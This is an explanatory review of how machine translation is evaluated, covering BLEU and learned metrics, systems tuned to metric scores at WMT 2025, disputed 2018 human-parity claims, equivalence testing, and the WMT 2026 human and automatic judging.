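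These warnings did little to change habits. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them, and 74.3% used no other metric, although researchers had proposed at least 108 alternatives in that time. A growing number of papers relied on differences in BLEU with neither a significance test nor a human evaluation. Many copied scores for competing systems from earlier papers, which is risky because research groups split text into words differently. Matt Post had shown in 2018 that such choices could change a BLEU score by 1.8 points, as much as many of the gains the papers reported.

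In the largest check of automatic metrics against human judgement, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues at Microsoft drew on 2.3 million human judgements of 4,380 systems (*To Ship or Not to Ship*, 2021). They measured how often each metric picked the system that people preferred across 3,344 pairs. BLEU did so for 74.6% of the pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss and 83.4% for COMET, a newer metric. They concluded that relying on BLEU alone had led to bad decisions about which systems to release.

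### Metrics that learn from human ratings

The translation company Unbabel introduced COMET in 2020. A neural network turns the source, the output and the reference into lists of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists even if they share few words. A smaller network compares the lists and predicts the rating a person would give. The developers train COMET on human ratings from past evaluations. This kind of metric can give the surgery paraphrase a high score. Related metrics such as CometKiwi work without a reference, and GEMBA prompts a general-purpose language model to grade the translation.

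A learned metric can still miss important errors. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) had a system generate many candidate translations and keep those with the highest COMET scores. Some of the selected translations contained wrong numbers or names, errors that COMET penalized too lightly.

Developers now use the same kind of search to improve their systems. Some use a metric to filter the training text. Others generate many translations and keep the one with the highest score, or the one the metric rates as most similar to the rest. Eleven of the 36 teams in the 2025 contest used this last method. Developers can also use the metric as a reward during training, so that the system changes in whatever way raises the score.

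Suppose a metric's score for a candidate is *S* = *Q* + *E*, where *Q* is the candidate's real quality and *E* is the metric's error. Picking the candidate with the highest *S* favors high *E* as well as high *Q*. If the two follow independent bell curves of equal width, on average half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is error. When all the candidates are good, *Q* varies little, so nearly all of the lead is error.

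That is roughly the situation with modern systems. Kanojia and colleagues took the translations that human judges rated best for each paragraph in 2025 and checked how well three metrics tracked the ratings within that group. The correlation was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. Any metric does worse on a narrow range of quality, but a developer choosing between good drafts has to work within that range.

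Selecting translations by a metric's score does more harm when the metric's errors follow a pattern. When Kanojia and colleagues used metrics to choose among candidate translations, some of the chosen translations were in the wrong language. Choosing the candidate that agreed best with other leading candidates reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because several candidates could agree with one another by being in the same wrong language.

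### The 2025 contest

When a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This general problem is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The clearest example in translation is Shy-hunyuan-MT, a fairly small system based on Tencent's Hunyuan model. In the 2025 WMT contest, it came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair that humans also evaluated, except English–Bhojpuri.

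For most language pairs, the preliminary WMT25 ranking averaged five scores, three from learned metrics and two from language models that graded the translations by the GEMBA method. Before the human results were in, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that developers had optimised some systems for these metrics. Averaging was meant to limit the effect, but they noted that learned metrics tend to agree with one another, so a system that exploits one may score well on the others.

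Shy-hunyuan-MT did less well with the human judges than on the automatic scores, though the gap varied by language. The table gives five language pairs in which it had come first on the automatic scores. The ranks count the human translation as an entry, and a range means the judges' scores did not clearly separate the entries.

| Language pair | Human ranking | Human score out of 100 | Best machine's score |
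| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English–Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English–Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English–Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

The organisers described its performance as "considerably lower" than that of the top systems, which is fair for the last three pairs but not the first two. It was also in the top group for Korean and close to the best system for Chinese, Russian and Serbian.

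The organisers suspect that training explains the gap. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had rewarded it for high scores on a larger version of xCOMET, one of the five components of the ranking, and on GEMBA, the method behind two more. Other systems whose developers had used metrics in training or selection also dropped when people judged them. This evidence is good but circumstantial, and confirming the explanation would require training the same system again without those rewards.

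Egyptian Arabic is the most dramatic result but probably the weakest evidence of overfitting to the metrics. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and learned metrics usually have no information about which variety the task requires. The human judges gave similarly low scores to AyaExpanse-8B, a general model that the organisers had simply asked to translate. Averaging the five automatic scores also hid a disagreement among them. All three learned metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT above GPT-4.1, while both language-model graders put GPT-4.1 first, as the human judges did by 77.0 to 3.2.

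Training on metrics can also produce real improvements. Among the systems that met the contest's limits on size and openness, Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best for ten language pairs. Another method, Direct Quality Optimization (*Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*), tunes a system towards translations that a learned metric rates highly. It improved a multilingual system's translations in every language, including those the researchers had not tuned it for, and human evaluators confirmed the improvement.

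A metric can keep helping developers improve a system after it has stopped being a fair way to judge that system, so Goodhart's law is too strong if it means that a target becomes useless. But a rising score doesn't show how much of the rise is better translation. Finding out requires measuring quality in a way the developers did not train on.

The organisers also used the automatic ranking to choose which systems people would judge, because they could have only about 18 judged for each language pair. For the other systems, the automatic rank became the official result. A system that translated well but scored badly on the metrics could therefore miss the human evaluation that would have shown its quality.

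### Automatic evaluation in 2026

The organisers dropped this filter for the 2026 contest. Kocmi (2026) announced in March, in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, that people would evaluate every system, though WMT reserved the right to leave out obviously bad ones.

Researchers have also begun using large language models to judge translations. Wu and colleagues tested how well automatic methods reproduced human rankings of eight translations of each text from the 2025 contest, into Chinese and into Russian. The best learned metric ordered a pair of translations correctly only about 53% of the time for Chinese and 54% for Russian. Language models that compared the translations two at a time did much better but were still far from reliable. The best one picked the translation with the highest human score for 22% of the Chinese texts and 37% of the Russian ones, compared with 12.5% by chance.

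The 2026 results are consistent with this. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces figures from that year's WMT comparison of evaluation methods. On an average of two measures of agreement with human judges, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.83 without using reference translations. More surprisingly, the largest version of xCOMET scored 0.68, below both spBLEU, a variant of BLEU, at 0.73 and chrF, a simple character-matching score, at 0.75.

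One possible reason is that developers now optimise for learned metrics and seldom for word matching, so the older scores are again somewhat independent of what developers optimise for. Another is that the 2026 references, according to WMT, were all corrected or selected machine output, so word matching partly measured how closely a system's output resembled that of other strong systems. The figures cannot separate these explanations.

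Machine-made reference translations can inflate the scores of the systems that produced them. Kanojia and colleagues found that chrF ranked 30 systems about as accurately with machine-made references as with human ones. But GPT-5.5, which had produced 23% of the machine-made references, got the highest chrF score of any system and came only eighth with human judges.

The metrics that chose those references also tended to overrate specialised translation models. On a 100-point human scale, the references they took from leading general models scored within two points of the strongest systems, while those they took from specialised models scored 14 to 17 points behind. Developers may have tuned some of the candidate systems on the same families of metrics, which would explain the overrating.

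The same could happen to language-model judges, since developers can train on their verdicts too, as Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers already had. The Hunyuan team built its own judge, TransRubric, which did slightly better than Gemini 3.6 Flash on the WMT data. The team then used TransRubric as the main measure of its new translation models.

In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared language models with human annotators across 70 language pairs and two public WMT datasets. On some tasks a model agreed with the humans as much as they agreed with one another, but both kinds of agreement were too low to rely on in most settings. Agreement was lower for minor errors than for major ones, and minor errors increasingly account for the differences between translation systems as those systems improve.

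## Had machines matched human translators by 2018?

BLEU penalises good paraphrases, so claims between 2016 and 2019 that machines had approached or reached human quality were based on human ratings.

Google came first, with the neural system it introduced in September 2016. Raters fluent in both languages scored translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 to 6. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports average scores for English to Spanish of 4.89 for the old statistical system, 5.43 for the new one and 5.50 for human translators. For Chinese to English, the averages were 3.69, 4.26 and 4.64.

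The paper described this as a roughly 60% reduction in translation errors, but the figure comes from ratings, not a count of errors. It is the share of the gap in scores between the old system and the human translators that the new system closed. Mediocre human translations make that gap smaller, and these scored well below 6. Google's researchers claimed only to be approaching "average bilingual human translators" on some test sets. They also warned that the sentences were fairly simple and that raters, seeing them in isolation, did not always understand them well enough to judge.

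### Microsoft's claim

In March 2018, Microsoft's *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined human parity as "no statistically significant difference" between people's scores for a machine's translations and their scores for human translations of the same text. By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05).

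Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, and a human translation the company had commissioned averaged 68.5. The difference was not significant, so Microsoft announced parity.

Microsoft had followed the field's accepted practice. The test texts, the slider method and the rating software all came from WMT. The researchers mixed in deliberately damaged translations to catch careless raters, and repeated the evaluation on other samples. They could have compared their systems with WMT's own human translation of the texts, which scored only 62.1, significantly below the systems, but they thought it was faulty and paid for a better one. They said that parity did not mean the translations were free of errors, and that it might not extend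 to other languages or subjects. They also published the translations and the ratings, which most of the later criticism relied on.

The published scores already gave some reason to doubt that Microsoft's systems had matched human translators. Microsoft ran six rounds of rating, three on one sample of sentences and one on each of three others. In five of the six rounds, the commissioned human translation scored above all of Microsoft's systems, though never by a statistically significant margin. The headline figures pooled the three rounds on the first sample, the only one of the four samples on which a Microsoft system scored higher overall than the human translation.

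### Chinese that began as English

WMT saved money by using the same texts to test translation in both directions. About half of the 2,001 sentences in its 2017 Chinese–English test came from Chinese news. The rest came from English news and had been translated into Chinese by translators, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into English.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, expected this half to be easier for a machine, because translators tend to simplify. The ratio of different words to total words was indeed 13% higher in the text originally written in Chinese. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, split Microsoft's ratings by the original language and found that the tie was an average of two opposite results:

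| Original language | Sentences | Human translation | Microsoft's best system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 92 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| English | 89 | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| Both | 181 | 68.5 | 69.0 |

Systems other than Microsoft's showed the same effect. In the WMT contests of 2017 and 2018, nearly every system scored higher on text originally written in the target language. The average advantage was less than 2 points for Russian–English but 18 for English–Latvian.

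The table also shows that the test was small. Microsoft had reported at least 1,827 ratings for each system, but raters had scored only 181 different sentences, about nine times each. Repeated ratings make the scores for those sentences more precise but reveal little about how the system handles others.

Toral and colleagues also reanalysed Microsoft's ratings from all the rounds. For text originally in Chinese, the human translation was rated higher than the machine's (p = 0.06 in one statistical model and p < 0.05 in another). Microsoft's data therefore come close to refuting its claim for the kind of text that a Chinese–English translator receives.

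Some of the human translations were also poor. One sentence was originally written in English as "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover", where DTLA is downtown Los Angeles. Microsoft's human translation from the Chinese was "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA". The machine produced "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover", which is better. Microsoft had told its translators to work from scratch, but Toral and colleagues suspected that the translators were inexperienced or had lightly corrected machine output.

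### Sentences and whole articles

Microsoft's raters saw sentences in random order, whereas its human translators could see whole articles. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested whether this difference mattered in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*. They hired professional translators to compare the commissioned human translation with the output of Microsoft's best system, using only articles originally written in Chinese. Each rater judged some isolated sentences and some complete articles, without knowing which version was the machine's.

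Raters judging accuracy preferred the machine translation 50% of the time and the human translation 41% when they saw single sentences, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.24). When they saw whole articles, they preferred the human translation by 52% to 37% (p < 0.05). The change between the two conditions is also unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.01 if the ratings are treated as independent). A separate group judged only the quality of the English and preferred the human translation in both conditions.

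Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep names consistent. In a six-sentence article about an app, the human translator always called the app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". In another article, the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" became the "Python Cultural Festival" one sentence later. Someone who reads only the second sentence in English cannot tell that the name is wrong.

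### Which raters, and which human translation

The evaluation by Toral and colleagues used two professional translators and three language-technology researchers who were native speakers of Chinese. On text originally in Chinese, both groups ranked the human translation above Microsoft's, but the difference was statistically significant only for the professionals, whose scores showed a gap nearly three times as wide. Agreement within each group was low but higher among the professionals, at 0.25 compared with 0.13 for the researchers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

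Graham and colleagues criticised both re-tests for relying on a few raters who agreed little with one another, and for using a ranking method that WMT had abandoned. These are fair reasons to distrust the exact size of the gap. But random disagreement usually hides a difference between two translations, so it can't easily explain why the professionals found one. A preference that the few raters happened to share could explain it.

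The two teams behind the re-tests then worked together on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They ordered a second human translation from another agency, which had a native English speaker revise it. The revision made the translation read well but lost some of the content. Of 150 sentences, 62 were missing words that mattered to the meaning, compared with 22 in the first human translation and 34 in the machine's. When professional translators judged whole articles for accuracy, they preferred the first human translation to the second by 64% to 27%. They preferred the second to the machine's by 50% to 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Under Microsoft's definition, then, the machine had matched the second professional translation of these articles in accuracy but not the first.

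One of the paper's authors also classified the errors without knowing which translation was which. At least one error appeared in 118 of the 150 sentences in the machine translation, 103 in the second human translation and 81 in the first. Microsoft had used nearly the same categories on the same system and found incorrect words in fewer than 8% of sentences, whereas this annotator found them in 57%. The harder sample cannot account for most of that difference. An error count for a machine translation is therefore hard to interpret unless the same annotator has also counted the errors in a human translation.

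### "Super-human" results at WMT

In WMT's 2018 contest, a system from Charles University in Prague scored significantly higher than a professional agency's translation from English into Czech. The organisers warned against taking this as evidence of parity and said their methods needed updating. In 2019 they used only text originally written in the source language and showed raters the sentences of each article in order. Even so, a Facebook system significantly outscored the human translation from English into German. It tied with the human translation from English into Russian, and several systems tied with the human translation from German into English.

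*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) re-tested Facebook's system in all three translation directions. Fourteen evaluators, eight of them translators, ranked about 300 sentences per direction and could see the whole source article. The table shows the translators' preferences, excluding ties.

| Direction | WMT 2019 result | Preferred the human translation | p |
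| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–Russian | Tie | 499 of 905 | < 0.01 |
| English–German | Machine ahead | 222 of 432 | 0.6 |
| German–English, translation A | Used as the reference | 255 of 529 | 0.4 |
| German–English, translation B | Tie | 325 of 544 | < 0.001 |

The human translators therefore did better than the machine in Russian, and the machine's lead in German disappeared, though the tie there survived.

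For German–English, WMT's raters had not seen the German. They scored each translation by comparing it with human translation A, so a second human translation, B, could lose marks for being different from A. Toral's translators, who could read the German, thought B was better than A. WMT's raters had probably marked B down for differing from a weaker translation, while the machine's output happened to be closer to A.

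The only non-translator who evaluated this direction preferred the machine translation to both human versions by a wide margin. Toral asked whether such opinions should count, since most people who use machine translation are not translators. They should count for predicting whether readers will be satisfied. But satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the machine can replace a professional, because a reader who doesn't know the source language cannot notice what a translation has left out.

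The Prague system's developers re-examined their own result in *Transforming machine translation* (Popel, Tomkova and colleagues, 2020), this time giving raters the context and asking for separate scores on adequacy, fluency and overall quality. Professional translators more often rated the machine's sentences better than the agency's on adequacy (49% to 33%), but they preferred the agency's on fluency (64% to 23%) and overall (56% to 32%). Other Czech speakers agreed about adequacy and fluency but had no significant preference overall.

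So whether the machine had matched the agency depended on how much a rater cared about style. The machine's lead on adequacy is the best evidence from this period of a machine beating professionals at anything, and it held up with context and expert raters. But it may partly reflect the agency's habits, because many of the agency's errors were additions or omissions. In 2019 WMT told its translation company not to add or omit information, and the human translation then beat the same system by 91.2 to 86.9. WMT collected only one overall score, so its results don't show whether the machine was still ahead on adequacy.

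The developers also showed people isolated sentences and asked whether a human or a machine had translated each one. Nine of 15 participants, including three professional translators, could not reliably tell the Prague system from the agency. Only one of 16 had the same trouble with Google Translate.

### Marking every error

A rater who gives a translation a single score decides privately how much each fault matters. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) requires trained annotators to mark each error and record its type and severity. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) used it in *Experts, Errors, and Context* to re-examine WMT's 2020 contest. They deducted 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor ones and 25 for a sentence too garbled to analyse. Professional translators with access to the whole document marked ten versions of each text, including human translations.

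They also collected simple 0-to-6 ratings from crowd workers and from other professionals. The table shows the rank under each method of the human translations and of the machine translation that scored best on MQM. Each direction had ten versions, though WMT had not ranked Chinese–English human translation A.

| Translation | WMT | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
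| English–German, human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English–German, human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English–German, human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| English–German, best machine | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Chinese–English, human A | not ranked | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese–English, human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese–English, best machine | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

For Chinese–English, WMT's crowd workers ranked a human translation last of nine versions, but professionals later ranked it above every machine translation. WMT's English–German raters were researchers and translators, so the use of crowd workers cannot fully explain the problems with that evaluation.

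MQM explains only part of the reversal, because professionals using the simple scale also ranked every human translation above the machine output. Crowd workers had used the same scale, so the difference between the two groups' results came from the raters. MQM did show the gap more clearly. The best Chinese–English system averaged 5.0 penalty points per segment, usually a sentence, compared with 3.4 and 3.6 for the human translations. In English–German, the best system averaged 2.0, compared with 0.8 and 0.9 for the two ordinary human translations.

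These results make it unlikely that machines had generally matched professionals at translating news two years earlier. They also cast doubt on the one tie that remained after Toral's re-test, English–German in 2019. Toral had suggested that the human translation in that test might not have been as good as possible.

### Five recommendations

The joint paper by Läubli and colleagues turned the lessons of the Microsoft case into advice for anyone testing a claim of parity:

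1. Use professional translators as raters.
2. Have them judge whole documents.
3. Have them judge fluency as well as adequacy.
4. Don't edit the human translations so heavily for fluency that they lose accuracy.
5. Use texts originally written in the source language.

The evidence for these five recommendations comes from small experiments on one kind of text, translated in one direction, with one to five raters in each part. The later work on German, Russian and Czech mostly supports them. WMT had already adopted the fifth and part of the second by 2019. None of the five addresses the statistical definition of parity.

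### What a missing difference shows

Microsoft's definition of parity made sense at WMT, where it originated. WMT groups systems together when their scores do not differ significantly, and it matters little whether two research systems share a rank. But as Läubli and colleagues pointed out, the word "parity" suggests evidence that two things are equal. A test may find no difference simply because it is too weak to detect one.

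Suppose translators compare 200 pairs of translations. They prefer the human version in 92 and the machine's in 78, and call 30 ties. By the usual approximation, p is about 0.28, so the difference is not statistically significant and the machine counts as having achieved parity. Yet the human version won 54% of the untied comparisons, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 47% to 62%, so the machine could be slightly better than the human or clearly worse.

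Now suppose they compare 800 pairs and the proportions stay the same. Then p is about 0.03, and the result no longer counts as parity, though neither translator has become better or worse.

If parity means finding no statistically significant difference between human and machine translations, a developer is more likely to "achieve" it with a small test than with a large one. Using careless raters or showing them isolated sentences also helps, because anything that makes two translations harder to tell apart makes a significant difference less likely. Researchers normally have a reason to run sensitive experiments because they hope to find an effect, but under this definition they benefit from not finding one.

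A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) measured the power of 4,004 comparisons that Microsoft had made between translation systems, typically with about 600 ratings for each system. Federmann had also co-authored the parity paper. For Chinese–English, these tests could reliably detect a difference of 2.6 points out of 100, but two systems typically differed by only 1.5. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many ratings. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found underpowered experiments throughout research on language processing.

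Equivalence testing, a standard method in drug trials, puts the burden of proof on the person claiming equality. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. The interval is 90% because the method combines two tests, one for each direction, with a 5% risk of error in each.

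Say the margin is five percentage points, so that the human's true share of untied comparisons must lie between 45% and 55%. These are the results for the two tests above and for a much larger one:

| Untied comparisons | Human preferred | 90% interval | Microsoft's definition | Equivalence test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 170 | 92 | 48% to 60% | Parity | Not shown |
| 680 | 368 | 51% to 57% | No parity | Not shown |
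| 10,000 | 5,200 | 51% to 53% | No parity | Equivalent |

In the last row, the test is so large that a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Under Microsoft's definition, the machine would not have reached parity, even though it is just as good for most purposes. The definition can therefore lead to a false finding of either parity or a gap.

The same calculation gives an interval of 47.4% to 55.3% for the surviving claim from 2019, the English–German result of 222 out of 432. That interval extends just beyond a five-point margin around 50% but fits within a six-point margin, so researchers need to choose the margin before they see the data. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the calculation treats the ratings of Toral's two translators as independent even though they judged the same sentences.

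The right equivalence margin depends on how the translations will be used. A difference that nobody would notice in football reports might be unacceptable in medical instructions, where one would also want a separate limit on serious errors. Equivalence testing also cannot fix a badly designed evaluation. With enough crowd workers rating isolated sentences, a system could pass convincingly and still produce worse articles than a professional translator.

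Proving equality also takes many comparisons. If a machine and a human translator were evenly matched, researchers would need about 860 untied comparisons for an 80% chance of showing they were equal to within five points. That is roughly twice as many as Toral's translators made for English–German.

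## Can human translators still serve as the yardstick?

For decades, evaluators treated a human translation as the right answer and measured how far machine translations fell short of it. WMT's judges now rate the human translation alongside the machine translations, and it often does not rank first.

Kim and colleagues found that in WMT's MQM error annotations, the human translation ranked first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of three in 2024. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), which reports the official results, placed the human translation in the top group for seven of 11 pairs. Reaching the top group is easier than ranking first, because the group can hold several entries. In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues found the human translation in the top group for only six of 15 pairs, while Google's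 Gemini 2.5 Pro was in it for 14.

The languages and texts changed every year, so these counts don't show a steady decline. The quality of the human translations varied too. The Chinese–English one from 2023 came 12th of 16 and had marked errors in 87% of its segments, while the Japanese–Chinese one from 2024 came second of 15.

### Choosing harder texts

A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. The organisers of the 2025 contest tried to prevent this by difficulty sampling, which means choosing texts that a program predicts machines will translate badly. They tested 60 systems, 36 from participating teams and 24 they added themselves.

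1. The organisers collected far more material than they needed, including about 2,700 YouTube videos for each source language.
2. A neural network predicted how well machines would translate each paragraph. It saw only the source text, never a translation.
3. The organisers averaged the predictions for each document and kept the hardest documents. For speech, they discarded 90% of the clips.
4. They read what was left and removed anything garbled.

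For English news, they also limited the search to opinion pieces, which tend to use more complex language than event reports.

Error rates on such texts will overstate how often a system fails on ordinary ones. The comparison with humans is less affected, and any bias probably puts the machines at a disadvantage, since the network selected for texts that are hard for machines to translate. This makes it more striking that the human translation was missing from nine of the 15 top groups.

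Some direct evidence suggests that the newer texts are harder. In *North Small Translate*, a report from the AI company Cohere, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) had people mark the errors that the same strong system made on WMT's 2024 and 2026 texts. The table shows the share of segments with at least one major error.

| Language | 2024 texts | 2026 texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 6.6% | 17.5% |
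| French | 7.6% | 13.9% |
| Italian | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| Spanish (Mexico) | 14.2% | 34.9% |
| Chinese | 14.4% | 18.1% |
| Japanese | 14.6% | 28.9% |
| Arabic | 19.7% | 34.9% |
| German | 22.9% | 37.1% |
| Korean | 29.9% | 19.3% |
| Average | 15.8% | 24.0% |

The report calls the 2024 texts "nearly solved" for these major languages. That is reasonable in the sense that the test can no longer rank strong systems, but nearly one segment in six had a major error. The two evaluations also took place in different months with somewhat different annotators, which may be why the Korean result was the opposite. The report discloses that its lead author helps to organise WMT.

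Another approach is to collect only failures. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples in 109 languages. For each one, at least eight of ten machine translations had to break a rule written for that example, while a human translation had to pass. One source sentence is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech as "sestry", which means female nurses.

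Such examples show developers what to fix, but they cannot show whether humans are better overall, because they are designed so that humans pass and most machines fail. Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen had the same limitation.

### The 2026 contest

WMT changed both the human translations and the judging in 2026. Ten language pairs had no human reference, and many of the remaining references were post-edited machine output. The official report, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, names the changes to the judging in its title, "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

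"Contrastive" means that a judge sees several translations of a document side by side, marks minor and major errors in each, and gives each a score from 0 to 100. Written descriptions explain the scale. A score of 85 or more means the translation needs little or no proofreading, and 20 or less means someone must translate the text again. WMT explained that "dynamic" means weaker systems receive fewer ratings as the contest goes on, which leaves judges more time for the close comparisons.

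Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tried the method on ten English–Japanese translations from 2025, one of them human. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the average time per segment from 78 seconds to 54 and the average disagreement between two judges from 20 points to 17. The human translation rose from fifth place to third, and its gap to the leader shrank from 4.9 points to 1.9. With only 97 segments, this could be partly luck, but the 2018 re-tests also found that better judging conditions helped the human translation.

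Kanojia and colleagues recalculated the 2026 results from the published judgments, which contain more than 100,000 ratings of 48 entries. In the 16 language pairs they studied, human translation from scratch came first. Post-edited human translation came eighth, behind six machine systems, when they averaged over segments, but second when they averaged over documents. The two rankings differ because a spoken document counts as one segment, while a software document can contain 37. Averaging by document gives speech much more weight, and the post-editors did well on speech.

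An automatic judge reached nearly the opposite result. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, mark errors before the human judgments came out. It gave post-edited translation an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, and translation from scratch an average rank of 13.3. In Czech–German and Czech–Vietnamese, where both kinds competed, it ranked the post-edited version first and the translation from scratch 15th. Kim, Park and Kim suggest that the model may prefer polished text, or may penalise translators who depart from the structure of the source. The human judges' high scores for translation from scratch favour the second explanation.

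First place for unaided humans is less decisive than it sounds, though, because human translations appeared in only six of the 16 pairs and the machines competed in more. Kanojia and colleagues call their ranking descriptive for this reason. Their own machine-made references also competed, so they can serve as a common marker:

- Human translation from scratch beat the marker by 5.7 points on the segments they shared.
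- Post-edited human translation beat it by 5.8 points.
- Six of the strongest machine systems beat it by an average of 5.9 points across all 16 pairs.

On this rough measure, the best machines and professional translators were about level. However, the machines' margin was only 3.4 points for Icelandic and 3.2 for Estonian, two languages in which the translators had worked from scratch, so humans may still have been ahead there.

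Newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, came too late for the contest. *Hy-MT3* reports scores of about 89 out of 100 for both on the same texts, but it used language models as graders and included no human translation.

### When the reference is wrong

A flawed reference does most harm when an automatic metric treats it as the right answer. In the full title of their paper on reference errors, Kim and colleagues claim that human references are no longer the best translation "and Metrics Do Not Notice". To test the second claim, they deliberately damaged references in German, Chinese and Korean and checked whether a metric scored the same machine translation higher against the damaged reference than against the clean one. A good metric should almost never do this.

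The metrics worked well despite typing errors and stray sentences. They did worst when the experimenters swapped names, for example by attributing a Vicente Siso painting to Pablo Picasso. The scores from the learned metrics MetricX and xCOMET were then higher with the wrong name than with the right one in 23% and 27% of cases, and those from the character-matching metric chrF were higher in 98%. When the researchers used damaged references to rank nine systems, up to eight of the 36 pairs changed order.

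The paper's conclusion that no metric detects wrong names is too strong, since MetricX and xCOMET usually favoured the correct reference. The chrF result also looks odd, because changing a name should make a reference less like an unrelated translation, yet scores rose by an average of 43 points. Something besides the names had probably changed.

The claim that human references are no longer the best translations rests on three language pairs from 2024. The evidence supports it well for the translations WMT had bought for those pairs, but does not show that machine systems would have beaten the best available translators.

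### Which human?

A reference translation is one translator's or agency's work on a single commission. WMT's 2024 contest had two human translations of its English–German texts, and the same evaluation ranked them sixth and ninth of 19. Whether a system had "beaten humans" could therefore depend on which translation it was compared with.

The instructions given to translators matter too, as WMT's 2019 results suggested after it told its translators not to add or omit information. WMT (2026) announced another update to its instructions for that year.

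The effect of time is harder to see in the results. The English texts for 2025 came to about 46,000 words. At 8.7 words a minute, the average speed of the translators in ALPAC's small experiment, translating them into one language would take about 88 hours before any revision. A translator paid by the word earns less per hour with every extra check, and has a reason to start from machine output even if told not to. Machine output that is better than a rushed draft may still be worse than what the same translator could produce with another day and a reviser.

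Post-editing makes the comparison less clear, because the "human" translation is then partly machine output. In the 2026 data, post-edited translations had fewer marked errors per segment than translations from scratch (0.81 compared with 1.22) but slightly more major ones (0.36 compared with 0.30). The two groups were translations of different texts, so this is only weak evidence, but it fits Bar-Hillel's worry that people overlook serious mistakes in smooth text.

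The people who judge translations also differ in the errors they find and the scores they give. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled professional translators found 90% of the errors that WMT's assessors had marked, but the assessors had marked only 21% of the errors the translators found. Tencent's team had ten annotators with English degrees score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English. The scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of almost 16 points, many times the gap between the leading entries in a contest. Large samples can average out random disagreement, but they cannot reveal errors that a whole group of judges tends to miss.

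"Human level" therefore means little until someone specifies the human translator and the working conditions. A usable claim might be that a system's Icelandic translations of software text score within two points of those by a professional software translator who was paid by the hour, worked from scratch with a glossary, had a week to finish, and had a colleague check the result. Another translator could then repeat the test, and buyers could see whether the comparison resembles the service they would otherwise pay for, which for many is now quick post-editing.

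### Where machines are still uneven

Speech was the hardest kind of text in both 2024 and 2025. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents but 74.7 on those with video or screenshots. Human translators working from scratch scored almost the same on speech (83.4) as on everything else (83.8). The texts and languages were not identical, but a likely reason for the difference is that WMT supplied automatic transcripts containing errors. A person watching the video can hear what the speaker said, while a system that reads only the transcript has to infer it.

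Specialist vocabulary is still a problem even when the user supplies it. In Cohere's tests, each system received a glossary and had to use its terms. The best general models used about 92% of them and Kocmi and colleagues' own system used 90%, but Google Translate used only 38%. Real documents seldom come with a complete glossary, and the organisers of WMT's 2026 terminology contest concluded in their report's title that finding the terms is harder than using them.

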